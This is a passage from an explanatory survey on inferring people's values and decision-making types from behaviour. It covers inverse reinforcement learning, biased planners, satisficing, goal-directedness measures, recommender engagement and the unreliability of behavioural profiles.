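They also tried the method on agents with systematic biases, which no value of β describes correctly. Fitting β improved the inferences about short-sighted agents and about agents that cared mainly about the best moment of an experience. It didn't help with agents that were too optimistic or pessimistic about outcomes. Even where it helped, it often did much worse than using the correct model of the bias.

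For short-sighted agents, the best-fitting β was nearly the same across reward functions, so a value measured on one task also fit others. It varied much more for optimistic agents, which means a value measured on one task may not fit another. An observer can detect this problem by fitting β separately on several known tasks and comparing the results.

Passing that check isn't enough to identify the reward function. When the agent was extremely short-sighted, with a discount factor of 0.1, the fitted β was stable and the Boltzmann-rational model matched the behaviour closely. But it matched about equally well for every reward function the researchers sampled, so the observer couldn't tell which one was true. The behaviour of an agent that hardly looks beyond its next move reveals little about its longer-term goals, even to an observer who knows precisely how noisy the agent is.

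Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven people, who each worked through five reward functions on a similar grid with slippery controls. For each reward function, the researchers fitted β to the person's responses on the other four. The fitted β gave better inferences from demonstrations than the default. Seven people are too few to show how large the benefit usually is, but here, unlike in most of this research, the mistakes were real and the researchers knew the true rewards, having assigned them. Ghosal and colleagues admit that the method depends on being able to "incept" a reward function into someone's head. People may also be more or less careful when they pursue a goal of their own than when they steer towards coloured squares on a researcher's instructions.

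### Asking people, and watching how they decide

The seven participants also judged which of two complete paths was better. This takes no steering and very little planning. Someone choosing between "buy a membership, exercise and enjoy the benefits" and "go home" doesn't need to work out where buying a membership might lead. If poor planning keeps that person away from the gym, their answer can reveal values that their behaviour doesn't show.

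Ghosal and colleagues measured in simulation how much an observer learns from the most informative request for a demonstration and from the most informative comparison between two paths. The observer learns more from a demonstration when people choose carefully, because it singles out one path from all the possible ones. When people choose carelessly, the observer learns more from a comparison, even if people are equally careless in both. A careless demonstration is likely to follow a path that reveals nothing about the person's values, whereas the observer can pick two paths to compare that differ in exactly the respect that matters.

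People are also likely to be more careful in one kind of task than in another. In the user study, participants answered the comparisons almost perfectly but struggled to demonstrate good paths with the slippery controls. Fitting β separately for each kind of response made little difference to inferences from comparisons alone, but it was particularly helpful when the algorithm could choose what to ask for next. The default β gave the demonstrations too much weight, while the fitted values let the algorithm account for the errors and ask for comparisons instead.

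The participants did well at comparing paths whose value they had just been told. When people compare things they value for themselves, the order of the questions or an irrelevant number can influence their answers, as research on constructed preferences has documented. Their answers can also depend on when they are asked. The naive hyperbolic discounter would say at the front desk that exercising beats going home, then say the opposite on the gym floor, and would be sincere both times. An observer can test whether somebody's answers are consistent by asking again on another day, but deciding which of two conflicting answers counts requires a normative assumption.

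Where people look before they choose can reveal which options they considered. If a camera had shown that the shopper never glanced at the cheaper peanuts, the robot would not have inferred a taste for flashy packaging. Clicks provided similar evidence in the planning experiments by Dubey and colleagues. But where people look depends on their values as well as their limits. A shopper who dislikes a brand may have learned to skip its shelf.

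Response times are ambiguous in much the same way. Someone who pauses for a long time before taking the fruit may find the cake and fruit almost equally attractive, or may just be reading the label. To use the pause as evidence about values, the observer needs a model of how people spend their time while deciding, and has to check that model on choices where the values are already known.

Rawat and Rust describe a method for inferring rewards and mental effort together that at least allows such a model to be refuted. The method assumes that people choose how much attention to give each decision. Before estimating anything, the observer tests whether any combination of a reward function and a cost of attention could explain the recorded choices. If none could, the person does not make decisions this way. Passing the test doesn't prove that the person does, because a different rule could produce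 the same choices.

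## Whether behaviour reveals what type of agent is acting

Knowing how someone makes decisions would be useful even without knowing what they value, because someone who plans badly needs different help from someone with a false belief. But people's choices depend on both their values and how they decide, so an observer can mistake one type of agent for another just as easily as one value for another.

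### Three gym-goers with the same rewards

In the gym example, a hyperbolic discounter at the front desk values the plan to join, exercise and enjoy the benefits at 1, but on the gym floor values the rest of the plan at −1. The naive agent therefore joins and then goes home, while the sophisticated agent never joins.

Skalse and Abate add a resolute agent, which sticks to the preferences it had at the start. On the gym floor, it still weights the workout (−16) by 1/2 and the benefits (30) by 1/3, so exercising is worth −8 + 10 = 2 and it exercises. The three agents have the same rewards and discounting, and differ only in how they handle the shift in their preferences. Exponential discounters' preferences don't shift in this way, so for them the three types are the same.

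Each of the three behaviours also fits somebody quite different.

| Behaviour | Hyperbolic discounter who values fitness | Someone else who would do the same |
|---|---|---|
| Joins and exercises | Resolute | An exponential discounter with γ = 0.7 |
| Joins and goes home | Naive | Someone who enjoys signing up for things but dislikes exercise |
| Goes straight home | Sophisticated | Someone who doesn't care about fitness |

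An observer who can change the situation can separate some of these pairs. If the gym hands out free passes that let people start on the gym floor, the exponential discounter still exercises. The resolute agent goes home, because it now makes its plan on the gym floor, where the effort of the workout counts in full. For the last pair, the gym could offer a contract that forces members to exercise. The sophisticated agent would pay up to 1 extra for it, because at the front desk the plan is worth 1 if the agent can be sure of carrying it out. Someone who doesn't care about fitness wouldn't sign even if the contract were free.

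### Why knowing the type is not enough

Suppose the observer knows that a gym-goer is a naive hyperbolic discounter with *k* = 1 and β = 0.8, and that going home is worth 0. The gym-goer joins on 69% of visits and, once on the gym floor, goes home 69% of the time. At least two sets of rewards fit these frequencies exactly.

| | Wants to be fit | Enjoys signing up |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for joining | −1 | 1 |
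| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Reward for the benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Value of joining to a naive agent | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising to a naive agent | −1 | −1 |
| Best plan with exponential discounting, γ = 0.7 | Join and exercise | Join and go home |

An assistant would need the information in the last row to help this person. It should help them get past the bias if that is all that keeps them from exercising, but leave them alone if they just like signing up. The observer has identified the person's type perfectly but still can't tell what the person would do without the bias.

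Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is very general. They first extend potential shaping to other kinds of discounting. Two reward functions differ by naive potential shaping if, in each state, switching from one to the other changes the naive agent's Q-values for all actions by the same amount, and the definition for sophisticated agents is analogous. A short formula gives the shaped rewards under exponential discounting, but other kinds of discounting require calculating them backwards from the end of the episode. The behaviour of a noisy naive or sophisticated agent determines the reward function only up to the matching kind of shaping.

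Therefore, for every reward function, there is another that produces the same behaviour in the observed agent but a different best plan for an exponential discounter. This holds in nearly every environment where episodes are certain to end, unless the two ways of discounting give the same weight to a reward one step away. In the example, those weights are 0.5 and 0.7. The result also applies to resolute agents and agents that ignore everything beyond a fixed number of steps.

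This is a problem for preference purification, the attempt to work out what people would choose without their biases. Infante and colleagues doubted that a purified preference always exists. Here it does exist, and the observer knows exactly which bias to remove, but the behaviour still doesn't determine what the preference is. But the theorem concerns behaviour in a single environment. The medicine that halves the chance of any benefits would let an observer tell these two people apart, because it would lower the value of exercising to −8.5 for the one who wants to be fit and leave it at −1 for the other.

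### A shopper who stops at good enough

The agents so far all calculate Q-values of some kind. Consider a shopper who instead takes the first option worth more than 5 to her. The first item on the shelf is worth 6 to her and the second is worth 9. She takes the first item without seeing the second, so an observer who assumes she compared them will wrongly infer that she prefers the first.

If the order on the shelf stays the same, watching her choose from other selections doesn't expose the mistake. Suppose the shop also sells items worth 4 and 2, displayed after the others, and that she takes the best she has seen when nothing is good enough. Whichever items are in stock, she chooses as an ideal maximiser would who ranked the 6 first, then the 9, the 4 and the 2.

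Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean (2015), in *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice*, showed that when the search order varies at random, a satisficer's choices vary only among the options that are good enough, and all her other choices still look like ordinary maximising. If the shop shuffles its shelf, our shopper takes the 6 and the 9 equally often when both are in stock, but she never takes the 4 when either is available.

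Shuffling removes the false preference for the 6 but doesn't reveal the true preference for the 9, so a Boltzmann-rational model fitted to the shuffled choices would give both the same reward. Shuffling also leaves the shopper's type uncertain. Aguiar and colleagues show that satisficing is a special case of random utility if the probability of each search order doesn't depend on what is in stock. In random utility models, people choose the best option according to preferences that change from one occasion to the next. The same choices could therefore come from a shopper who looks at everything but whose preferences change from day to day.

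A record of what she looked at would help tell the two apart, because the moody shopper would inspect both items and the satisficer would stop at the first. In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin found in an experiment on search that most subjects went through the options one by one and stopped at the first that was good enough. *A Satisficing Choice Model* takes the same approach to consumers, using data on both what they chose and the order in which they evaluated products.

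To learn that she prefers the 9, the observer has to make her pickier. In the simplest model of search, a person's threshold is set where the expected gain from looking at one more option equals the effort of looking, measured on the same scale as the options. If options are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the expected gain at a threshold *u* is (10 − u)²/20. A threshold of 5 therefore implies an effort of 1.25. If a better website cut that effort to 0.2, her threshold would rise to 8, and she would pass over the 6 and take the 9. Caplin and colleagues found that people's thresholds responded systematically to changes in the decision environment. The method would fail with somebody who uses 5 out of habit and doesn't adjust it.

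### Sorting people with bingo cages

Experimental economists often make types easier to identify by setting the goal themselves. El-Gamal and Grether (1995), in *Are People Bayesian?*, studied which rules people use to combine new evidence with what they already know. Their 257 subjects, students from four colleges in the Los Angeles area, made 4,520 decisions in total.

1. The experimenters secretly picked one of two bingo cages. Cage A held four balls marked N and two marked G, and cage B held three of each. The students knew that the chance of A was one third, one half or two thirds, depending on the round.
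2. The experimenters drew six balls from the chosen cage, putting each one back before drawing the next, and announced the results.
3. Each student said which cage the balls had come from. They didn't find out whether they were right until the end of the session.

More Ns make cage A more likely, so a sensible rule sets a minimum number of Ns for choosing A. This minimum can depend on how likely A was to begin with. There are 512 such rules, and three turned out to be prominent.

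| Rule | Ns needed when A starts at 1/3 | Ns needed at 1/2 | Ns needed at 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Representativeness (ignores the starting chance) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Conservatism (gives the starting chance too much weight) | 6 | 4 | 2 |

For example, if the prior probability of cage A is one third and the draw is four Ns and two Gs, the posterior probability of A is 41%, so a student using Bayes' rule would choose B. A student using representativeness would choose A, because the draw matches the contents of cage A exactly.

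El-Gamal and Grether assumed that each student followed one rule throughout but sometimes picked a cage at random. Their procedure chose the rules and assigned each student to the one that best fitted that student's answers.

| Rules allowed | Bayes' rule | Representativeness | Conservatism | Decisions made at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 257 | – | – | 38% |
| 2 | 162 | 95 | – | 30% |
| 3 | 120 | 93 | 44 | 28% |

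Adding rules always improves the fit, so El-Gamal and Grether imposed a penalty for each one, and with the penalty two rules did best. Whether the 44 students are classified as conservative therefore depends on how heavily the researchers penalise extra rules. El-Gamal and Grether also note that some of the students who seem to use Bayes' rule may show weaker forms of conservatism.

The labels for individual students are less reliable than the overall picture. Bayes' rule and representativeness give different answers in only two of the 21 combinations of starting chance and number of Ns. Those two came up in 1,025 decisions, about four per student. When El-Gamal and Grether simulated people who used Bayes' rule but chose at random 30% of the time, the procedure assigned the wrong rule to about 15% of them. They had collected the data for another purpose, and thought that more starting chances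 and more draws would have separated the rules better.

A student's type also seems to depend on the stakes. El-Gamal and Grether randomly divided the students into a group that received a flat fee and a group that could win $10 for a correct answer. When the procedure allowed two rules, it assigned Bayes' rule to 68% of the students who could win money and 58% of the others. The estimated share of random decisions was 26% in the first group and 35% in the second. A label from one session may therefore not apply when the same person is choosing a pension. A label for software may also soon be out of date. According to *Who is More Bayesian* (2025), successive versions of ChatGPT went from doing worse than people on tasks like this to following Bayes' rule almost perfectly.

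### When the true type is missing from the list

An observer who leaves out a type can mistake some of its behaviour for noise. In the first row of the results table, where only one rule is allowed, all 257 students are classified as users of Bayes' rule who choose at random 38% of the time. When representativeness is added, 95 of them are classified under that rule instead, and the estimated noise falls. Nothing in the one-rule analysis would have revealed these students. The one-rule model easily passed a goodness-of-fit test, because the test only checked whether it did better than assuming that everyone always names the same cage, apart from random errors.

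In this experiment the missing type could only show up as noise, because the researchers assumed the students wanted to name the right cage. An observer who has to infer values as well can mistake it for a preference. Suppose cage A had started at one third in every round. A student who used representativeness would choose A after four Ns, when its probability was only 41%. A student who used Bayes' rule would make the same choices if a correct A were worth between about 1.4 and 2.8 times as much to them as a correct B. El-Gamal and Grether's design prevents this confusion by also including rounds in which A starts at two thirds. Students who ignore the starting chance choose A too often when it starts at one third and B too often when A starts at two thirds, and no fixed preference for either cage explains both errors.

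IRL algorithms that choose between types have the same weakness. Evans and colleagues allowed only for consistent, naive and sophisticated planners. If a diner simply entered the first acceptable restaurant, their algorithm would have had to classify the diner as one of those three and attribute any mismatch to noise or unusual tastes.

Houser, Keane and McCabe (2004), in *Behavior in a Dynamic Decision Problem*, tried to avoid listing the types in advance. Their subjects faced a difficult problem in which each choice affected later opportunities, first for practice and then for money. The experimenters set the payoffs, so they only had to infer how each subject valued the future consequences of a choice. They modelled this with a flexible formula and estimated its shape and the number of types from the data. They found three groups, which they called near-rational, fatalist and confused.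 The near-rational group came close to the best strategy, while the fatalists chose as if their decisions had little influence on what happened later.

People who did well when practising tended to do well for money, but the match was far from perfect. Houser and colleagues attribute the differences partly to people switching type as they learned or tried harder, and partly to errors in their own classification. Their method can discover types nobody had thought of, but it relies on known payoffs. If the payoffs were unknown too, a fatalist could look like someone who doesn't care about the future.

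### Agents and devices

All of these methods assume that the person is trying to achieve something. Some researchers have asked whether behaviour can support even that assumption. They usually start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in treating a system as having beliefs and goals when doing so helps us predict what it does.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) shows how to calculate the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device from its behaviour. A system is an agent if the best way to predict it is to assume that it pursues a particular goal fairly well, and a device if it is easier to predict by listing how it reacts to each input. The observer starts with even odds, works out how probable the behaviour is under each description, and updates by Bayes' rule.

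They tested this on a triangle moving around a maze with four coloured balloons. They modelled the triangle both as an agent that could be heading for any of the balloons, with some rate of random mistakes, and as a device whose next move depended only on its last move and on what was directly in front of it. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each path's probability, so lower numbers mean better predictions, and a difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

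| Path | As a device | As an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with 92% probability |

The third row is encouraging for the study of bounded agents, because the method still classified the triangle as having a goal despite its many mistakes. But the result depends heavily on which hypotheses are listed, and near-certainty about one of them doesn't mean that the list includes the right one. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon, then switched to another on the way. Its score as a device was 64.5. Its score as an agent was 92.1 if agents had to keep the same goal, and 30.3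 if they could occasionally switch. Allowing switches therefore changes the odds from about a trillion to one that the triangle is a device to several hundred trillion to one that it is an agent, even though the path is the same.

Whether the triangle that turned at walls counts as an agent also depends on which goals the observer considers. Its goal might have been to avoid walls, but the observer considered only balloons as goals. Orseau and colleagues think that the simple rule "turn when there is a wall in front" makes a goal unnecessary here. They call their definition relative because the answer depends on the observer's knowledge and computing power. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. A system can be an agent in this sense without doing any planning. The network that chose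 moves for the Go program AlphaGo reacted directly to the board without searching ahead, yet "it wants to win" describes it far more briefly than a list of its millions of weights.

### Measuring how strongly a system pursues a goal

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) give each system a score instead of placing it in one of two categories. They adapted maximum causal entropy IRL, which infers a system's goal, to measure how well any goal explains the system's behaviour. The score is the improvement in prediction over random guessing.

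Suppose a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. If we assume it wants cheese, the best prediction gives that choice a probability of 80%, and the average log-probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that chose at random would score 0.

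A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, and mention that one could add a minus sign to the scores of systems that do worse than chance. The sign can be misleading for bounded agents. For example, we could measure how strongly a naive gym-goer who always joins and always goes home pursues the benefits of exercise. The measure doesn't include a naive planner among its models of behaviour, and the model that fits best is of somebody trying to avoid getting fit.

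MacDermott and colleagues also tried the measure in a small grid world with a cliff, a goal and a wind that sometimes blew the agent off course. As they made an agent choose at random more often, its score fell towards zero. They then measured optimal agents while enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for pursuing the true goal fell, because reaching an easy goal is weak evidence of trying. When the algorithm could look for any goal, the score stayed high, which correctly indicated that the agents were pursuing something. But a narrower goal explained their behaviour better than the true one, because they always went to the nearest goal squares.

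A theorem in the same paper also shows that if a system can affect an outcome only through some earlier step, it will score at least as high for pursuing the step as for pursuing the outcome. For example, someone who exercises only to get fit will seem at least as committed to exercising as to being fit.

The score depends heavily on what the observer measures. Any system that never acts randomly gets the maximum score for pursuing its own actions, just as the smoker can be read as perfectly greedy. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals only over other variables, such as where the system ends up. But if the observer leaves out the variable that the system's goal concerns, the score will be too low, so a low score is not evidence that the system has no goals. The observer must also be able to try other policies in the same environment, so recorded behaviour alone is not enough.

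Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no measure of this kind can be objective. One of their arguments is that goals described at different levels of detail can produce the same behaviour. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and in most mazes these goals lead to the same path. Another is that behaviour is harder to interpret when agents interact. If two mice compete for the cheese and one moves away from it, the other can't tell whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard think a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues could accept much of this, since they describe their score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. A score can still help compare two systems on the same task with the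 same variables, but it can't establish that either has a goal in any deeper sense.

A recent experiment with a language model shows how hard it is to separate goals from rules of thumb. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through small mazes. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key on 17% of its runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. This behaviour is consistent with the model attaching some value to keys, but also with it relying on a rule that keys are usually worth having in puzzles like this.

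The model also made more mistakes in larger and more cluttered mazes, so a purely behavioural test could have confused lack of ability with lack of interest in the goal. Arghal and colleagues therefore trained small classifiers to read the model's beliefs from its internal activity. They recovered a rough map of the maze, with approximate positions for the model and the goal, and found that the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Such a map lets an observer check whether a wrong turn was sensible given what the model believed, but it doesn't explain why the model goes after useless keys.

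## What mistakes cost when people are profiled

The consequences of an error in an inferred reward function depend on how the function is used. A navigation app only has to predict which road a driver will take. A video service that aims to please its viewers has to know what they want, which may differ from what they watch. A clinic or lender that sorts people into types needs a description of their decision-making that holds over time and across situations. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others.

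### Predicting what people will do

The Google Maps system is the largest published test of IRL as a way to predict behaviour. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) reports a 16–24% improvement in route quality, measured by the share of trips on which the system's best route exactly matched the one the traveller took. For cars worldwide, this share rose from about 43% to 50%. The baseline system chose the fastest route after applying hand-set penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

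A match counts as a success whatever the traveller's reason for choosing that route. If a driver takes a slow road out of habit, the system scores well by recommending it. The trips also came from people using the app's navigation mode, so some travellers were presumably following its earlier advice.

A street in Nottingham has a gate that is never closed, but the map wrongly marked the street as private property, which gave it a heavy penalty. Drivers used it anyway, so the algorithm gave the gated stretch a large positive reward to offset the penalty. That reward clearly doesn't reflect anybody's preference for driving past the gate. If someone corrected the map but kept the learned reward, the system would overrate the street.

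Accurate prediction also revealed little about how travellers decide. Barnes and colleagues tested different behavioural models with the same kind of reward function in nine cities. A maximum-entropy model matched 50.1% of car trips. A model in which travellers weigh up many routes for the first ten steps, and assume the best route after that, matched 50.3%. The researchers suggest that people may plan in this mixed way, but a difference of 0.2 percentage points is weak evidence for it.

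They acknowledge that their system will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users really prefer. In a navigation app this usually does little harm, because a driver who gets a poor suggestion loses a few minutes or ignores it. It would do more harm if a city used the same rewards to set a toll. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) lists six possible reasons why a traveller seems to avoid a toll road: the price, a school deadline, having no vehicle available, not knowing enough about the options, congestion, or a gap in the GPS record. A flexible reward function can fit the behaviour in all six cases, but lowering the toll would directly address only the price.

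### Serving what people want

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare online platforms to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could refill the bowl because the guest obviously likes crisps, but the guest may be hoping somebody will take it away.

In their model, a user looks at one item after another. After each item, there is a probability *p* that an impulsive self wants another, in which case the user carries on without thinking. Otherwise a thoughtful self decides whether to stay. The thoughtful self remains interested after each item with probability *q*. While that interest lasts, an item is worth *v* on average, and afterwards it is worth nothing. Each item also takes up time that would have been worth *W* elsewhere. This gives

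expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In each formula, the first part covers the items the user wanted and the second covers those the user watched after having had enough. The thoughtful self foresees this and stays away if the expected value is negative. The table uses v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | p | q | Session length | Value to the user |
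|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not tempting | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 10 |
| Tempting | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 6 |
| As tempting as the user will accept | 0.91 | 0.90 | 20 | 0 |
| Not tempting, but interesting for longer | 0 | 0.95 | 20 | 20 |

A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish the last two rows. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only how tempting its content is, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit. If the content becomes any more tempting, the user quits. This would explain why some of the heaviest users of social media suddenly delete their accounts.

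The platform in this model tries to make its users happy, but fails because it treats what they do as what they want. If the more tempting items are also better, raising *p* can help the user up to a point. The model relies on a normative assumption, which Kleinberg and colleagues state openly, that the thoughtful self's preferences are the user's real ones.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how far what Twitter users engage with differs from what they want to see. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected two sets of tweets for each. One was the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose by predicting what the user would engage with. The other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users saw both sets mixed together and said whether they wanted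 to see more tweets like each one.

Participants rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent ones, a very small difference. They rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's choices also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, but given these ratings, the extra time was poor evidence that they were getting more of what they wanted. The audit does not show that the algorithm served users worse overall, since they slightly preferred its choices. It also covered a single moment, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

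For news, the gap may be wider. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults said they preferred high-quality sources, but their engagement showed no such preference. The feeds they built themselves were less like an engagement-maximising feed than randomly ordered feeds were. Some may have been naming the news they thought they should read. Even so, an algorithm that learned only from their clicks would have moved their feeds away from what they asked for.

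### Judging what kind of person someone is

Psychologists often fit learning models to people's choices and treat the fitted numbers as traits. One is the learning rate, which is how far a person shifts their expectations towards the latest outcome. Someone who thinks an option pays off half the time, and then sees it pay off once, will raise their estimate to 54% if their learning rate is 0.07 and to 89% if it is 0.77. The experimenters set the rewards in these studies, so nobody has to infer the person's values. If the numbers don't describe a stable trait even when the rewards are known, a profile that also has to infer values is unlikely to do better.

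In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks in one session.

| Task | Average learning rate after a reward |
|---|---|
| Find a coin in one of two boxes, when the right box changes without warning | 0.77 |
| Learn which flower each butterfly prefers, from unreliable feedback | 0.22 |
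| Learn which button goes with each picture, from reliable feedback | 0.07 |

The same people did these tasks, and their learning rates differed more between tasks than between individuals. Some of the difference comes from the models, because the model for the button task attributes part of the learning to working memory. But people also seem to adapt to the task, since learning fast helps when the right box keeps changing.

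A trait could still show up as people ranking similarly across tasks. Eckstein and colleagues found some evidence of this, since people's learning rates and the randomness of their choices in the butterfly task weakly predicted the same measures in the other two tasks, after allowing for age. But measures from the box and button tasks did not predict each other. The learning rate for bad outcomes even changed in opposite directions during childhood, falling in one of these two tasks and rising in the other. The researchers also tested their method on simulated people whose parameters were identical in every task, and it detected the match, so the method probably did not cause the inconsistencies.

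Other researchers have given people the same task twice and measured reliability on a scale where 1 means that the second test reproduces the first and 0 means that the two are unrelated. In *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* (2023), Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues waited five weeks between tests. On a task with stable odds, the reliability of learning rates was between 0.02 and 0.27, depending on the model and the fitting method. Short personality questionnaires given to the same people had reliabilities between 0.67 and 0.93. *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters* reports higher reliabilities for learning tasks, 0.45 to 0.63 for most parameters in a task with four options. Practice can also change the results. In *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, people's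 estimated sensitivity to reward and punishment almost tripled between the first session and another three days later.

The newest of these studies, and one of the largest, is *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* by Pike, Board and colleagues (2026). They gave five tasks to 548 people and retested 115 of them after two weeks. The average reliability was 0.43, or 0.64 when they fitted a single model to both sessions. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who scores above average on the first test has about a 64% chance of doing so again when reliability is 0.43, and about a 72% chance when it is 0.64, compared with 50% by chance alone.

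Parameters meant to measure the same thing in different tasks were mostly unrelated. Their correlations with symptoms of poor mental health were about 0.1, so each parameter accounted for about 1% of the variation in symptoms. Such parameter estimates may help researchers compare large groups, but they are too unstable to support a judgement about one person.

Engineers are nevertheless building systems that carry a profile from one setting to another. In *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) use a language model to infer from people's shopping clicks what kind of person would make those choices. The system reconstructs which products were on the page, so it is less likely to be wrong about the options a shopper could see. It then writes a description of the shopper's interests, values and way of deciding. In tests on records of Amazon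 shopping sessions, these descriptions supported predictions about the shoppers at least as well as descriptions based on interviews did. The researchers, who work at JPMorganChase, also built a prototype banking app that uses profiles inferred from browsing to choose its content and layout. The system assumes that people's beliefs and the options they saw can explain what they did, so it may mistake a lapse for a belief or a taste.

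### Rare types and false alarms

Even a much better test would often be wrong about rare types. Suppose a lender wants to find compulsive gamblers, who make up 1% of its customers, and has a test that is right about 95% of people, whether or not they gamble. Out of 10,000 customers:

- 100 are compulsive gamblers, and the test flags 95 of them.
- 9,900 are not, and the test wrongly flags 5% of them, or 495.

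The test flags 590 people, of whom 95, or 16%, are compulsive gamblers. The other 84% may lose a loan because of a condition they don't have. If half the customers were compulsive gamblers, the same test would be correct for 95% of the people it flagged.

Real tests of how people decide are less accurate than this. In the bingo-cage experiment, the sorting procedure mislabelled about 15% of simulated people who used Bayes' rule. If a test were right 85% of the time, only 5% of the customers it flagged would be flagged correctly.

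Testing the flagged customers again would help a lot if the second test's errors were independent of the first's. About 90 gamblers and 25 others would then fail both tests, so the lender would be right about 78% of the customers flagged twice. But errors in the behavioural model tend to recur. If the test treats spending at three in the morning as a sign of compulsion, it will flag a night-shift nurse every time.

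### Limitations read as values, and values read as limitations

If an observer mistakes a person's limitation for a value, the person gets either more of what they were struggling with or no help. Tran and colleagues point out that someone who seems to prefer staying at home may have children to look after or no transport they can use. A planner who believes the person prefers to stay at home has no reason to provide a bus, so the person stays at home and the next year's data appear to confirm the profile.

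The opposite mistake leads the observer to override something the person cares about. Suppose a patient declines life-prolonging treatment because she would rather spend the time at home. A system that classifies her as short-sighted may keep pressing her to accept. It can treat her objections as further evidence of short-sightedness, so this mistake can also be self-reinforcing.

In the Twitter audit, Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets the user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Users still favoured their own political side when they stopped to think about each tweet. Some researchers regard favouring one's own group as an automatic bias that algorithms exploit,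 and an earlier study of Facebook supported this for groups defined by race or religion. The Twitter finding is tentative because each feed drew on only about twenty tweets. If it holds, a designer who filtered out this political preference as a bias would be overriding a preference that users endorse. There may be good social reasons to do so, but the designer couldn't justify it as giving users what they really want.

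Which mistake is worse depends on what the observer plans to do. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a probability *P* that someone watches videos late at night because of poor self-control, and not because they enjoy it. Intervening has a cost of *A* if they enjoy it, and doing nothing has a cost of *B* if they lack self-control. Intervening is better when P × B is greater than (1 − P) × A, which means when

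P > A / (A + B).

Suppose the lost sleep does 4 units of harm. An unwanted reminder does 1 unit, so the assistant should send one if *P* is above 20%. Blocking the videos would do 12 units if the person enjoys them, so the assistant should do that only if *P* is above 75%. An unsure assistant can therefore still justify a mild step that the person can ignore. However, it can't work out *P* from the viewing record alone, because *P* also depends on what the assistant assumed about people beforehand.

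### Using profiles more carefully

These problems are a reason to limit how people use profiles, but not to abandon them. A video service has to choose recommendations somehow, and ignoring behaviour would waste useful evidence.

An observer can report every reward function that fits the behaviour reasonably well, not only the best one. In the gym example, the person who hates exercise and the person who loves it both want the gym to stay open, so an assistant can act on that without knowing which of them it is helping. After an injury the two might want different things, and the assistant should then ask. Chen and colleagues partly do this by generating several interpretations of each shopper, which they found essential for predicting personality accurately. But their system then combines the interpretations into one profile, which can hide important disagreements between them.

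Tran and colleagues recommend matching each claim to the evidence for it. If a model predicts trips it was not trained on, that supports using it for the same population on the same roads. Using it in another city requires a test there. Researchers who want to claim that the model has recovered what travellers value need to see how people respond to a change, such as a toll or a road closure, or test the method on data where they know the true values. By the same standard, a lender that wants to label its customers should check that the label is stable over time and applies to borrowing, not only to shopping.

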